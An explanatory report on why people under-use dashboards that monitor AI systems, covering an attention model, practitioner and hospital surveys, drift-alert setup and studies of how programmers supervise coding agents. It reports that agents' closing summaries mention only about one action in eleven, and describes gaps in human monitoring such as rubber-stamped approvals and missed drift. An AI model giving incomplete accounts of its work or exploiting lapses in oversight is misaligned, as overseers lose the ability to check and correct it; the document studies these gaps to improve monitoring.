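# Why people under-use dashboards that monitor AI systems, and whether usability barriers are the cause

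## What a monitoring dashboard for AI is and what using one involves

A monitoring dashboard for AI is a screen that gathers measurements, logs and alerts about a running AI system so that a person can judge whether the system behaves as intended. Engineers have long used similar screens for servers and websites, mostly to see whether a machine is running and how fast it responds. Those measurements are not enough for AI, because an AI system can go wrong while the machines it runs on work normally. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and practitioner sources, describes systems that stay available and return technically valid responses while their accuracy, fairness or safety gets worse. A fault in the output that triggers no error message or failed check is called a silent failure. Many tools exist for catching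 such faults (the review lists 60), but people who have them do not necessarily use them.

Suppose a small online furniture shop runs a customer-service agent, a language model that answers questions in a chat window, looks up orders and can issue small refunds. The shop's dashboard has six panels.

- The error rate is the share of requests that end in a technical failure, such as a timeout or a database call with a missing field. A polite, fluent, wrong answer does not count as an error.
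- Latency is how long the customer waits for a reply.
- Cost is what the shop pays for the model's use. A jump can mean more customers, or an agent going round in a loop.
- The drift chart plots how far recent messages differ from those of a reference period. Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives, or in what the data imply, that can make the model less accurate. A rising line shows that customers are writing about different things, which may or may not have made the answers worse.
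- Flagged conversations are the ones that a fixed rule, a trained classifier or a second language model acting as judge has picked out for a person to read.
- Traces are step-by-step records of what the agent did, including its tool calls and the text it produced along the way.

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes how traces are made. A programmer adds a few lines of code around the functions that call the model or a tool. Each call is then logged as an entry and linked to the earlier call that triggered it. Depending on the tracing software, the entry holds the inputs and results, the time taken, the number of tokens (fragments of words) and the money spent. The survey notes that detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence. A trace might record an 80-euro refund but not whether the agent had permission to give it.

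In March the shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14, but nobody updates the copy of the policy that the agent consults, so the agent keeps promising 30 days. Every conversation still finishes normally, and error rate, latency and cost don't change. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can complete a task without succeeding at it, as when a coding agent finishes building a program that still has bugs. In the shop, the evidence of the problem is in the other three panels. The drift chart moves a little as customers start writing about refused returns, a judge model may flag some of the angrier exchanges, and the traces show which document the agent quoted.

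### Who looks, and who has to go looking

The shop is a deployer, meaning a person or organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. The company that sold it the agent is a developer, meaning one that builds an AI model or a product based on one. The developer probably has its own dashboard covering hundreds of such shops. Consumers can have dashboards too. A parent supervising a child's chatbot account may get a page of settings, some usage figures and perhaps a warning about a worrying conversation. These people have very different ways to deal with a problem. The developer can change the product, the shop can correct the policy document or switch the agent off, and the parent can change a setting or talk to the child.

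A dashboard in the plain sense is a pull tool, meaning that a person has to open it to see the information. Push tools send the information to the person, as an email or a phone alert. Naveed and colleagues make the same distinction between notifications and things that "require active review", and they find that alerting runs automatically while the use of dashboards remains mostly manual. Most products offer both push and pull, and the boundary between them is a bit blurred. For example, a weekly summary email is pushed to the inbox, but somebody still has to open it.

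### Five steps at which use can fail

The dashboard helps only if somebody sets it up, opens it, notices the signal, understands it and acts on it. The shop can miss the return-policy fault at any of these steps and still truthfully tell an auditor that it has a monitoring dashboard.

Some parts of a dashboard take more work to set up than others. Error rate, latency and cost appear almost automatically once the tracing code is in place. The drift chart stays blank until someone chooses a reference period, and someone has to write down what counts as a bad conversation before the software can flag one. According to Naveed and colleagues, people still mostly choose the metrics by hand, with partial help from software for baselines and thresholds, and the same measurement can support different conclusions under different baselines. For example, if the shop's engineer uses the Christmas season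 as the reference period, all of spring will look like drift.

Suppose all six panels work. The engineer who built them opens the dashboard every morning for two weeks, sees flat lines and gets on with other work. Nobody decides to stop monitoring, and the link is still in a pinned message, but when a fault occurs in March, no one has opened the dashboard since January.

A support manager might open the dashboard one Monday in April. The error rate at the top is 0.4%, shown in green. Two screens further down, the drift line has slowly risen from 0.08 to 0.13. The manager sees the green number and closes the tab without noticing the rise in drift.

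A more careful manager scrolls down and sees the line but can't tell whether 0.13 is high. To find out, the manager has to read traces. The trace of a single return request has thirty entries. In one of them, the agent fetches the returns policy and quotes it accurately, so a reader who has forgotten that the document is out of date will see nothing wrong.

Even a manager who works all this out may be unable to fix the problem if only an outside contractor can change the agent's documents. The manager might write to the contractor, get no reply, and go back to dealing with the angry customers.

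Researchers divide monitoring into roughly similar stages. Naveed and colleagues list six (define, observe, detect, notify, analyze, respond), and Wang and colleagues, writing about agent operations, list four (monitoring, anomaly detection, root cause localization, resolution). Neither list includes a stage in which a person checks the dashboard. That omission is reasonable in surveys of techniques, but a pull dashboard does nothing unless someone opens it. The review also finds that software now does most of the detecting and alerting, while configuration and investigation still depend heavily on people. The shop's staff therefore get the most help in the middle of the process and the least at the start and end.

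### When rare looking is under-use

Under-use means looking at or acting on a dashboard less than would be worthwhile, given the time and effort it takes to look and the harm that looking could prevent. An agent that suggests file names can be wrong for a month and waste only a few seconds of each user's time, so opening its dashboard once a quarter may be plenty, and never opening it may be fine too. Quarterly visits would be too few for the furniture shop's agent, which makes promises about money all day. The right frequency depends on how often faults occur, how much damage they do before somebody finds them and how much effort a look takes, so a low visit count alone doesn't prove under-use. A team that opens the dashboard daily but never follows up on what it sees is also under-using it. If a dependable alert already covers the faults that matter, leaving the dashboard shut may be sensible.

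People seldom know what checking a dashboard could prevent. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 include no formal evaluation and only nine evaluate monitoring in live production. So anyone who concludes that a dashboard is under-used is usually partly guessing about what it would have caught.

Three barriers come up again and again as reasons for under-use, and they bite at different steps.

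Setup effort is the time, skill and coordination needed before a monitoring tool shows anything useful. The shop's drift panel may stay blank because of this effort.

Salience is how strongly a signal draws the attention of someone who isn't looking for it. Low salience mainly interferes with noticing, as with the drift line below the green number. It also affects opening, because a closed dashboard draws no attention.

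Feedback tells a user that the tool works, that their check was right or wrong, or that acting on it changed something. The manager who writes to the contractor and hears nothing lacks feedback at the acting step, which makes them less likely to open the dashboard next time. Weak feedback can also limit understanding, because someone who never learns whether 0.13 was a real problem is no better at interpreting 0.15.

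### A model of where attention goes

The psychologist Christopher Wickens and colleagues developed a model of where people look when several displays compete for their attention. Wickens, Goh and colleagues, in *Attentional Models of Multitask Pilot Performance Using Advanced Display Technology*, applied it to 12 instrument-rated pilots in a flight simulator. The model's name, SEEV, stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, who built it into a NASA simulation of human operators, write it like this:

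$$P(AOI) = s \cdot S - ef \cdot EF + ex \cdot EX + v \cdot V$$

AOI is an "area of interest", such as one instrument or one window. The capital letters stand for properties of the display and its surroundings, and the lower-case letters are weights for how much each property influences the observer.

- $S$ is salience. In this version a display is salient only while it is presenting an alert.
- $EF$ is the effort of moving attention there, in a cockpit the angle through which the pilot's gaze must turn. It is the only term that counts against looking.
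- $EX$ is expectancy, for which the modellers use the rate at which new events appear on the display. An altimeter in a steady descent scores low even though its reading keeps changing, because the pilot knows what it will show.
- $V$ is value: how important a task is, times how relevant the display is to that task, added up over the tasks in hand.

$P$ is meant as a probability, but the raw sum can be above 1 or below 0, so it is safer to treat $P$ as a score for comparing displays.

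The table uses invented ratings to compare the support manager's two options on an ordinary morning, the support inbox and the dashboard. Gore and colleagues convert "none", "low", "moderate" and "high" into 0, 0.333, 0.666 and 1 for expectancy and value. The table uses thirds for all four terms and sets every weight to 1.

| Display | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
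| Support inbox | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| Monitoring dashboard | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |

The manager rates the dashboard as more valuable than the inbox but chooses the inbox twice as often, because it is easier to reach and always has something new in it.

Changing one term at a time shows how each affects the dashboard's score of 2/3. If the dashboard sits permanently on a second monitor, effort drops to 0 and the score rises to 4/3, equal to the inbox's. An alert with a salience of 1 raises the score to 5/3, above the inbox's, for as long as the alert lasts. This works only if the manager can see the screen; if the tab is closed, the alert has to go to the inbox or the phone instead. Months of flat lines reduce expectancy to 0 and the score to 1/3. If checking the agent is not really the manager's job, value falls from "high" to "low" and the score is 0.

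The model has done well at its original purpose. In *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) report that it accounted for more than 90% of the variation in how long pilots looked at each area in studies of light aircraft, and for 75% in a Boeing 747 simulator. They also pooled 25 simulator studies of unexpected events, such as an obstacle on the runway or a warning light, and found that pilots missed 32% of them on average. Expectancy mattered a lot outside the window, where pilots missed half of the events that came as a complete surprise and 23% of those that followed an earlier failure. Some of that gap may come from a type of display, more common in the surprise studies, that draws the eyes down into the cockpit. Inside the cockpit, pilots missed 41% of events either way. In *Modeling the control of attention in visual workspaces*, Steelman, McCarley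 and Wickens point out that people can miss even a salient alert, because task demands and the surrounding display also affect whether they notice it.

The model fits the furniture shop imperfectly. It predicts where pilots already sitting at their instruments will glance over seconds, whereas people choose to open a dashboard, or forget to, over days. Treating a login as "effort" is reasonable, since *Effort in Human Factors Performance and Decision Making* (Wickens, 2014) reviews effort as a factor in switching tasks and getting information as well as in moving the eyes. Setup effort fits less well, because SEEV applies to displays that are already there, and before setup there is none. SEEV also has no term for feedback, so if feedback matters, it must work slowly, by changing what people expect to find and how much they value finding it.

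SEEV is still useful for describing the competing explanations of under-use. People who blame poor usability are talking about effort, both in setup and at every visit, and to some extent about salience, when a layout buries the drift line. They should expect use to rise when the tool gets easier. Those who blame the limits of human attention stress salience and expectancy. They argue that the signals are rare and faint, and that people are bad at catching such signals however convenient the screen is. Those who blame low payoff and missing responsibility are talking mostly about value. If they are right, neither a simpler setup nor a louder alert will do much for a dashboard that no one is responsible for checking.

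The last two explanations conflict over expectancy. Both start with a manager who has seen months of flat lines. On the attention account, the flat lines make the manager less vigilant, so they miss a fault that was worth catching. On the payoff account, the flat lines are fairly good evidence that there is little to catch, and a manager who stops looking has drawn the right conclusion.

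## How often people set up and open monitoring dashboards

To judge whether people like this manager check dashboards too rarely, it helps to know how often people check them. Published figures about "monitoring" are less useful here than they seem, because they mix three measures. Some count whether somebody has set up a tool or procedure that could reveal a fault, others whether a person opens the dashboard, and a few whether a person acts on what they see. In March, the furniture shop would have counted as monitoring its system only by the first measure.

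Surveys of AI teams mostly measure whether monitoring dashboards exist. The best counts of how often people open dashboards come from hospitals, where researchers have logged visits to dashboards unrelated to AI. Much of the evidence on whether people act on what they see comes from coding agents, since approving or interrupting an agent leaves a record.

### How many AI systems anyone monitors

*ML-Enabled Systems Model Deployment and Monitoring* (Zimelewicz, Kalinowski et al., 2024) reports a survey of data scientists, project leaders and others who work on machine-learning systems, with 188 complete responses from 25 countries. The survey asked what percentage of the projects in production have their models monitored, and the 160 people who answered gave widely different figures.

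| Share of production projects with monitoring | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Under 20% | 33% |
| 20–40% | 21% |
| 40–60% | 19% |
| 60–80% | 8% |
| 80–100% | 19% |

*Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (2024), a fuller report on the same survey, puts the average share of production models that were monitored at 38.7%, so most had no monitoring in respondents' experience. But many respondents were far from this average. A third had seen almost no monitoring, and a fifth had seen it nearly everywhere. An explanation of under-use has to cover both groups, and the split doesn't strongly favour any one explanation. Those who had seen monitoring nearly everywhere may have had better tools, more to lose from a fault, or a colleague whose job was to do it.

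The data have weaknesses. Zimelewicz and colleagues collected them between January and April 2022, before most companies had a language model or an agent in production. They recruited through partner companies and social media, and Brazil supplied more answers than any other country. Each answer also counts equally, regardless of how many projects the person had worked on. Where monitoring existed, it was often partial. While 63% of respondents said their projects track inputs and outputs, only 13% said they track fairness.

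A newer survey of 91 practitioners, *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), covers how people monitor. Most of them prefer automated monitoring, but many still rely on manual methods because suitable automation is complex or lacking. A survey that only asked people whether they monitor would probably make monitoring look more common than the survey by Zimelewicz and colleagues did, because someone who monitors two models out of ten could truthfully answer yes but would have answered "20%" to Zimelewicz and colleagues.

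Hospitals provide a better sample and more recent answers. The American Hospital Association regularly surveys US hospitals about their information technology, and Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed the results for the US government. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI inside their electronic health records, most commonly to predict how sick an inpatient is likely to become. Of these hospitals, 79% evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after putting them into use, and 58% did so for all or most. (The lower figure sometimes appears alone. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, report 58.1% from the same survey, which matches the "all or most" group.)

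Another 18% of the hospitals answered "don't know", leaving only about 3% that said they did no monitoring. The respondent is typically the chief information officer, chosen as the person who knows most about the hospital's health technology. A committee on sepsis or patient safety may have been checking the models every week without telling the respondent, but monitoring that the head of technology can't confirm is probably not very prominent.

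Hospitals could also answer yes in this survey without ongoing monitoring, because the question combined evaluation with monitoring. A hospital that tested its model once, three months after launch, could give the same answer as one with a daily dashboard. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* explains that the question concerned checks on data from the respondent's own hospital or health system, so a vendor's assurance shouldn't count. The 2023 survey didn't include the question, so there is no trend yet. However, the share of hospitals that checked all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% to 71% in a year.

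Only about half of the hospitals responded to the survey in 2024. Huang and colleagues found that those that didn't were more often small, rural and outside any hospital group. Both research teams weighted the answers to correct for this, but weighting can't correct for hospitals that skipped the survey because they had little to report. Chang and colleagues also found that 74% of hospitals hold more than one body accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and that a quarter hold four accountable. This could mean that the checking is thorough, or that each body assumes another is doing it.

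### How programmers supervise coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that writes software, runs commands and reads files for a programmer. The programmer usually supervises it in the window where they gave it the task, which can show the agent's plan, a live log of its actions, its requests for permission and a closing summary. Unlike a monitoring dashboard, this window needs no setup, and the programmer is often already in front of it. If they still skip the log, the effort of getting to it can't be the main reason.

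People mostly skip monitoring. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced programmers in the summer of 2025. The programmers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most made no special effort to read its reasoning. When they did look at logs, they "eyeballed" them. Several relied instead on crude cues, such as an agent taking suspiciously long. They put much more work into planning the task and reviewing the result.

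Programmers also took shortcuts when reviewing the agent's work. Many checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. They took passing tests as proof that the code was right, and spot-checked summaries and function names instead of reading everything. They tended to trust the agent in unfamiliar territory, and one shipped a feature in a language they hadn't known a month before. However, one participant read and approved every line of code meant for a larger system, while others let agents "run wild" on prototypes. This looks more like people checking more carefully when a mistake would do more harm than like laziness.

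Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, which also employed the researchers, and all 17 used agents heavily, so they aren't typical. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that live monitoring was rare because the tasks were small. When an agent finishes in a minute, a person has little time to intervene and not much to review. This explanation applies less to long tasks.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked similar questions a year later in a survey of 203 people who use coding agents. In the survey, 57% said they watch the agent's output and step in when needed. This seems to contradict the interviews, but the two may be compatible, since "watching" can include the quick glances that Dhanorkar and colleagues heard about. Only 20% said they log or audit what their agents do, which is the activity closest to using a monitoring dashboard.

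Wu and colleagues also asked about seven types of action for which an agent may request permission, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands. They found that 64% of respondents often approve at least one type without a close look. The figure was 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes and 67% among everyone else, a difference that could be due to chance. People who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices involving agents were *more* likely to approve without a close look (70% against 43%), and most of the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. So programmers can know that agents are dangerous, and review their code carefully, without checking what the agents are doing. The respondents were paid volunteers, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions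 after screening out bots, duplicates and rushed answers.

All of this evidence is self-reported, but Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, has usage records. The Decoder reports that, in a study the company published in February 2026, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the share is above 40%, according to a summary at jc-aiwiki. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions.

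Experienced users trust the agent more but also interrupt it more often, probably because beginners who approve every action can refuse a bad one before it happens and have less need to interrupt. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, a repost of Anthropic's summary of its findings, describes experienced users as letting the agent run and intervening only when needed. On that reading, experience changes the kind of supervision rather than simply reducing it, which counts against the idea that people just drift into neglect. However, the records don't include the number of faults in the 91% of turns that users didn't interrupt, so they can't be used to judge whether 9% is a lot.

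There are other explanations for the rise in automatic approval. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as reprinted by The Greek Courier, cautions that Claude Code required manual approval of each action by default. Some users may have wanted more automation from the start and taken a while to change the setting. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting than people who gave up after ten.

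Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off. The 25% figure is good evidence that many people would rather not be asked. The 97% figure is weaker evidence of inattention, because careful users would also approve nearly every request if nearly all were harmless. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for new sessions on most of its non-enterprise plans to an automated check that allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. Approval rates from before that change therefore describe supervision that many users no longer perform.

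Programmers usually see the agent's closing message. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared these messages with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions containing 355,942 actions. The messages mentioned about one action in eleven. A language model given only the message could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log, even though it only had to name the types of action. It is often sensible to leave out details, such as every file the agent opened. But the messages left out about as much in sessions that later needed a human correction as in sessions that didn't, so a sparse message is no sign that the reader should open the log.

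People may also pay little attention to monitoring because something else is doing it. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of how programmers supervise coding agents, describes people who hand routine monitoring and much of the reviewing to other agents and step in when needed. In that case, it may be sensible for them to open logs rarely.

### What access records from clinics show

Medicine has the best records of people opening dashboards. Clinical dashboards show doctors and nurses figures about their patients or their own work, such as how long patients stay or how often a doctor prescribes antibiotics. As with AI monitoring dashboards, busy people have to go and open them, and often find nothing new when they do. But a doctor looking at their own prescribing has a personal interest in the result that a support manager looking at a drift chart may not have.

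Bucalon, Shaw and colleagues (2022) reviewed 18 clinical dashboards in *State-of-the-art Dashboards on Clinical Indicator Data to Support Reflection on Practice*. Evaluations of 14 of them used clinical results or records of use, and only four included usability tests. About half of the dashboards were meant for daily use or a quick glance, and the rest for weekly or monthly use. Access counts therefore need to be compared with how often each dashboard was meant to be used, since one visit a month is enough for a monthly dashboard but too few for a daily one.

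In a trial by Patel and colleagues, monthly accesses to a clinical dashboard fell from 104 (by 40 users) to 55 (by 30 users) during the intervention period. The remaining users also visited less often, about 1.8 times a month each, down from an average of 2.6 for the earlier group. Setup can't explain this decline, because these users had already opened the dashboard.

The counts don't show why they lost interest. They may have grown bored, learned what they wanted to know in the first few visits, or found nothing on the screen that they needed to act on. An AI team could stop checking its dashboard for any of these reasons, like the engineer at the furniture shop who watched flat lines for two weeks. In another trial, only 28% of clinicians opened a dashboard about their prescribing at all.

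At a hospital in Toronto, some clinicians had never heard of the dashboards intended for them. *An evaluation of the clinician-facing research dashboards* (Kuburi, Foussias and colleagues, 2026) studied these dashboards, which summarise a young mental health patient's results from research assessments. About 63 clinicians had access, and seven agreed to an interview. One learned from the study invitation that the dashboards existed, and another had come across them by accident while reading a patient's chart.

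Clinicians who knew the dashboard called its layout clear and well organised, but they had trouble finding it among the general documents in the patient record. Notices went out by email, and one clinician said, "I have never stopped what I was doing because an email came in." The information was also out of date. An average of 251 days passed between a patient's consent and the finished dashboard, and 182 days in the more recent half of cases. One clinician said they had already formed their own view of the patient by then.

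The delay has no real counterpart in AI monitoring, where figures typically refresh within minutes or hours. The lack of awareness probably also occurs in AI monitoring, especially at large deployers where one team builds the dashboard and another handles the complaints. Wickens's model of attention doesn't cover this problem because it assumes the observer knows which displays exist. A sample of seven volunteers can't show how common the problem was in the hospital. But people who agree to talk about a dashboard are probably more interested in it than people who don't, so it is more telling that some of the volunteers had hardly used it.

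### The missing count for AI dashboards

Kuburi and colleagues wanted to report how many clinicians had used the Toronto dashboards, but the hospital's record system didn't allow it. None of the studies of AI systems described above counts how often anyone opened a monitoring dashboard either, and published access logs seem to be scarce or missing. The companies that sell the dashboards presumably have the logs, since web software normally records logins, but they have little reason to publish them if usage is low.

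Asking people how often they open a dashboard is a poor substitute for measuring it. The person who answers the survey is often not the person who would check the dashboard, so a chief information officer may tick "don't know". Respondents can also take "monitor" to mean an automatic alert, a one-off test or a daily visit. Memory is unreliable too. If someone asked the furniture shop's engineer in March how often they check the dashboard, the engineer might sincerely say "most mornings" because that was the habit when they last thought about it. Anyone whose job includes monitoring also has a reason to overstate how often they do it.

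Logs would also measure dashboard use imperfectly. They may count a dashboard left open all day on a second monitor as one visit, and five colleagues who share a login as one person. A manager who sees the green error rate and closes the tab leaves the same record as one who studies the drift line and correctly decides that it's harmless.

An access log would be far more useful if it also recorded how many people were supposed to look at the dashboard, which faults were present at each visit and what anyone changed afterwards. Suppose a team opens its dashboard 55 times in a month and changes nothing. Those visits may have been more than enough if the agent worked properly all month, but if customers were complaining about the same wrong answer throughout, the team missed the fault every time. To tell which happened, someone has to find the faults another way, such as by reading customer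 complaints, and compare their dates with the log.

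## The case that poor usability is the main cause

Perhaps the simplest explanation for an unopened dashboard is that it is tedious to use. On this view, people who run AI systems want to know when something goes wrong, but finding anything useful in the tools takes so much work that they give up or never start. The furniture shop's engineer might have kept checking after January if each check had taken ten seconds and produced a plain sentence about the returns policy.

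The best evidence that people want to monitor their AI systems is that some do it by hand. In *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, the 2025 survey of 91 practitioners, 19% of respondents monitored their systems manually and another 9% relied on feedback from users. *In-IDE Toolkit for Developers of AI-Based Features* (Sokolov, Gasparian and colleagues, 2026) reports that 58% of respondents to a survey by JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, manually test the AI features they build, while only 23% build automated pipelines with specialised tools. Some of these people may have systems too small to justify a tool. But reading a model's outputs one by one is slow and dull, so people who do it presumably care about the result.

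### A dashboard in another tab

Sokolov and colleagues point out that tracing tools usually come as separate services or dashboards, designed for machine-learning specialists who know which settings matter. Many of the people now adding language models to products are ordinary software engineers who spend their day in a code editor. To read a trace, they have to leave the editor, log in to a website and find the right run. The dashboard shows them a lot but gives no guidance on "what to do next". Using a separate website takes more effort, and it also makes traces easier to overlook because nothing in the editor reminds engineers that the traces exist.

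JetBrains has built a plugin for its Python editor to remove this barrier. When a programmer clicks Run, the plugin attaches to the program, opens a panel beside the code and updates it as the agent works. The programmer doesn't have to change any code or open an account elsewhere. By default, the panel leaves out most of what it has recorded. For one step it might show only the tool the agent called, and for the next only the model's last message, along with the time taken and the tokens used. Early usage figures were encouraging, though they come from JetBrains itself.

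The plugin suits a programmer who has just started an agent and wants to know what it did, but the shop's support manager never starts the agent. The manager's equivalent would be a panel inside the support inbox, which would show nothing new on most mornings. Convenient placement isn't always enough for programmers either, since those Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed mostly skipped logs already on their screens.

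Sokolov and colleagues attribute the low uptake to more than the tools. The first reason they give is that many of these engineers don't realise AI features need a different kind of checking from ordinary software. In eight interviews, they found that engineers without a machine-learning background often tried out a prototype themselves, released it, and then waited for production metrics and user feedback. In the JetBrains survey, 28% of respondents named complex or missing AI tools as a main challenge, while 56% named unpredictable behaviour that makes testing difficult, 53% named cost, and 52% named privacy and regulation. Some engineers might learn from a well-placed panel that there is something to check, but the panel would do little about cost or regulation.

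### The decisions behind one drift alert

Suppose the shop's engineer wants an email whenever customers start writing about different topics. Someone has to make at least eleven decisions to set up this seemingly simple alert.

1. Which property of the messages to track, such as topic, length or language. Microsoft, whose Azure cloud service includes model monitoring, suggests tracking only some of the inputs when a model has many, to save computing costs and reduce noise.
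2. How to sort messages into topics, and how many topics to use.
3. What to compare the messages with. The usual choices are the data used to train the model and recent data from live use. The shop bought its agent and has never seen the training data, so it has to use its own past messages.
4. Which formula turns the difference into a number.
5. How many days of messages each comparison covers, and how far back the comparison period lies.
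6. How often to run the check. Arize, which sells monitoring software, makes hourly checks the default but recommends daily ones for most business applications.
7. How long to wait for late data before checking. Arize gives two hours as an example.
8. How high the number must be for the check to fail.
9. How many failed checks trigger an alert. AWS's *View and edit alerts*, a help page from Amazon's cloud business, uses the example of two failures in the last three runs.
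10. Who receives the alert.
11. What that person should do about it.

The engineer could probably get through the list in an afternoon, but one poor choice can make the alert useless. Suppose that for the formula the engineer picks the population stability index (PSI), a common measure of how far two distributions differ:

$$PSI = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)\,\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $q_i$ is the share of messages about topic $i$ in the reference period and $p_i$ is the share now. The table uses invented figures for the weeks after the shop shortened its return period.

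| Topic | Reference period | Now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Products | 30% | 24% | 0.013 |
| Returns | 20% | 36% | 0.094 |

The total is 0.13, the same reading that puzzled the support manager in April. The engineer would probably set the alarm threshold at 0.2, which *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) describes as the standard industry setting. At that threshold, the engineer gets no email even though the share of messages about returns has nearly doubled.

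A threshold of 0.1 would have caught the change, but it would also flag more ordinary variation. How much more depends partly on the number of messages in each comparison. Singh simulated 30 days of monitoring on a standard dataset about people's incomes, without introducing any drift. With 50 records a day and a threshold of 0.2, PSI raised a false alarm on all 30 days. With 200 records a day, it raised false alarms on an average of 1.6 days, and with 300 it raised none. A different detector, left on its default settings, rarely raised a false alarm but also missed nearly all the drift that Singh later introduced. These results come from one dataset, and Singh sorted values into ten bins, which makes PSI fluctuate more than it would with the shop's three broad topics. But a shop that divided a small number of messages into many narrow topics could easily get frequent false alarms too.

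Software can make many of these choices. Microsoft offers a ready-made setup that fills in the metrics, thresholds, comparison data and schedule. For developers whose models already run on such a service, this weakens the argument that setup effort keeps them from monitoring. However, the defaults don't suit everyone. They compare new data with the recent past, so a problem that develops slowly or lasts long enough becomes part of what counts as normal. The alert email also goes by default to the person who set up the monitor. At the furniture shop that is the engineer, but only the contractor can change the agent's documents.

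A review of 94 sources by Naveed and colleagues proposes going further. Software would draft the whole configuration from a structured description of the system, including the consequences of a failure, and the system's owner and experts in the field would check the draft. The review calls for research comparing such drafts with manual configuration on the effort required and the usefulness of the alerts. This could save the engineer a lot of reading about window sizes. But someone at the shop would still have to write the description and decide how many wrongly promised refunds are too many and who should deal with them. Those decisions are difficult because they require knowledge of the business and agreement between colleagues, so "usability problem" doesn't describe them very well.

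### Charts that are hard to act on

Even a well-configured alert may leave its recipient with a number and no idea what to do. *A Human-Centric Perspective on Model Monitoring* (Shergadwala, Lakkaraju and Kenthapadi, 2022) describes this problem, based on interviews with 13 practitioners in fields such as finance, healthcare and online retail. The practitioners wanted relevant alerts that didn't overload them. One imagined a call at midnight about drift and said, "if there is no drift, I am going to be mad." Another, who had worked on a product that people used more at weekends, wondered how a monitoring tool would distinguish that weekly pattern from a real change. The interviews predate the spread of language-model agents and were mostly about predictive models, such as those that detect fraud.

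The interviewees also raised what Shergadwala and colleagues call the "so what" problem. They doubted that a monitoring tool's output would lead to concrete action that improved business results, or that non-experts would understand it. The support manager has this problem with the figure of 0.13.

Better design could fix part of this with little effort. The most useful clue is already in the PSI calculation, where 0.094 of the 0.13 comes from messages about returns. A dashboard that plots only the total leaves this out. It could display "Messages about returns have risen from 20% to 36%", with a link to ten of the conversations. The manager, who knows the new policy, would then have a reasonable chance of spotting the outdated promise. This is probably the most convincing example for the usability view, since the manager wanted to know, opened the dashboard, scrolled down to the right chart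 and failed only because of how it presented the result.

The interviewees' other wishes are harder to satisfy together. They asked for simple, unambiguous insights but also wanted to customise the tool for their own field. One wanted to overlay different time scales, business metrics and model metrics. Each option gives the engineer another decision to make. The interviewees also wanted people to keep control, so the tool should suggest retraining a model but not start it. Some of the human work in monitoring therefore remains because people want to do it.

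Some people may avoid monitoring tools because they overestimate the effort involved. A few interviewees worried that a tool would need all the software packages their model needs to run. Shergadwala and colleagues explain that it can usually work from the model's logs without running the model. Someone with the same worry might never try a tool that would have taken an hour to install, and a clearer explanation might help them more than a new interface.

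Shergadwala and colleagues recruited people who either build monitoring tools or need them, and two of the three researchers worked at Fiddler AI, which sells such tools. The interviews are a good source of complaints from people who already take monitoring seriously. They can't measure how many others don't, and those people matter a great deal for deciding whether usability is the *main* cause.

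### What 91 practitioners found difficult

*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* offers the most direct evidence for the usability view. It reports a survey of 91 people in 11 countries, mostly Pakistan (35%), Australia (23%) and the United States (20%). Two-thirds worked in teams of ten people or fewer, and about half had three years' experience or less with machine-learning systems. The researchers got 63 unpaid responses by advertising on LinkedIn and X and messaging people on LinkedIn who had worked with machine learning. They also recruited 30 people through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, and kept 28 of those responses after checking for attention and relevant experience.

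In this group, 77% said they monitor their production systems. The researchers asked those who monitor to describe, in their own words, what they find difficult, then sorted the answers into four categories.

| Difficulty | Share | What respondents described |
|---|---|---|
| Operational overhead | 40% | Learning and adapting tools, false alarms, computing and storage costs |
| Setup and configuration | 31% | Choosing metrics, setting thresholds, coordinating with colleagues |
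| Integration | 21% | Connecting the tool to existing software and data |
| Data | 8% | Missing correct answers to compare with, privacy |

The shares add up to 100%, so they appear to be shares of the difficulties mentioned, not of the people who mentioned them. Setup and integration together make up just over half. One respondent complained of a "lack of plug-and-play monitoring tools for small-scale systems". Another listed accurate drift detection, noisy alerts and "ensuring the monitoring dashboards were actually useful without being overwhelming", which covers nearly everything in the usability view.

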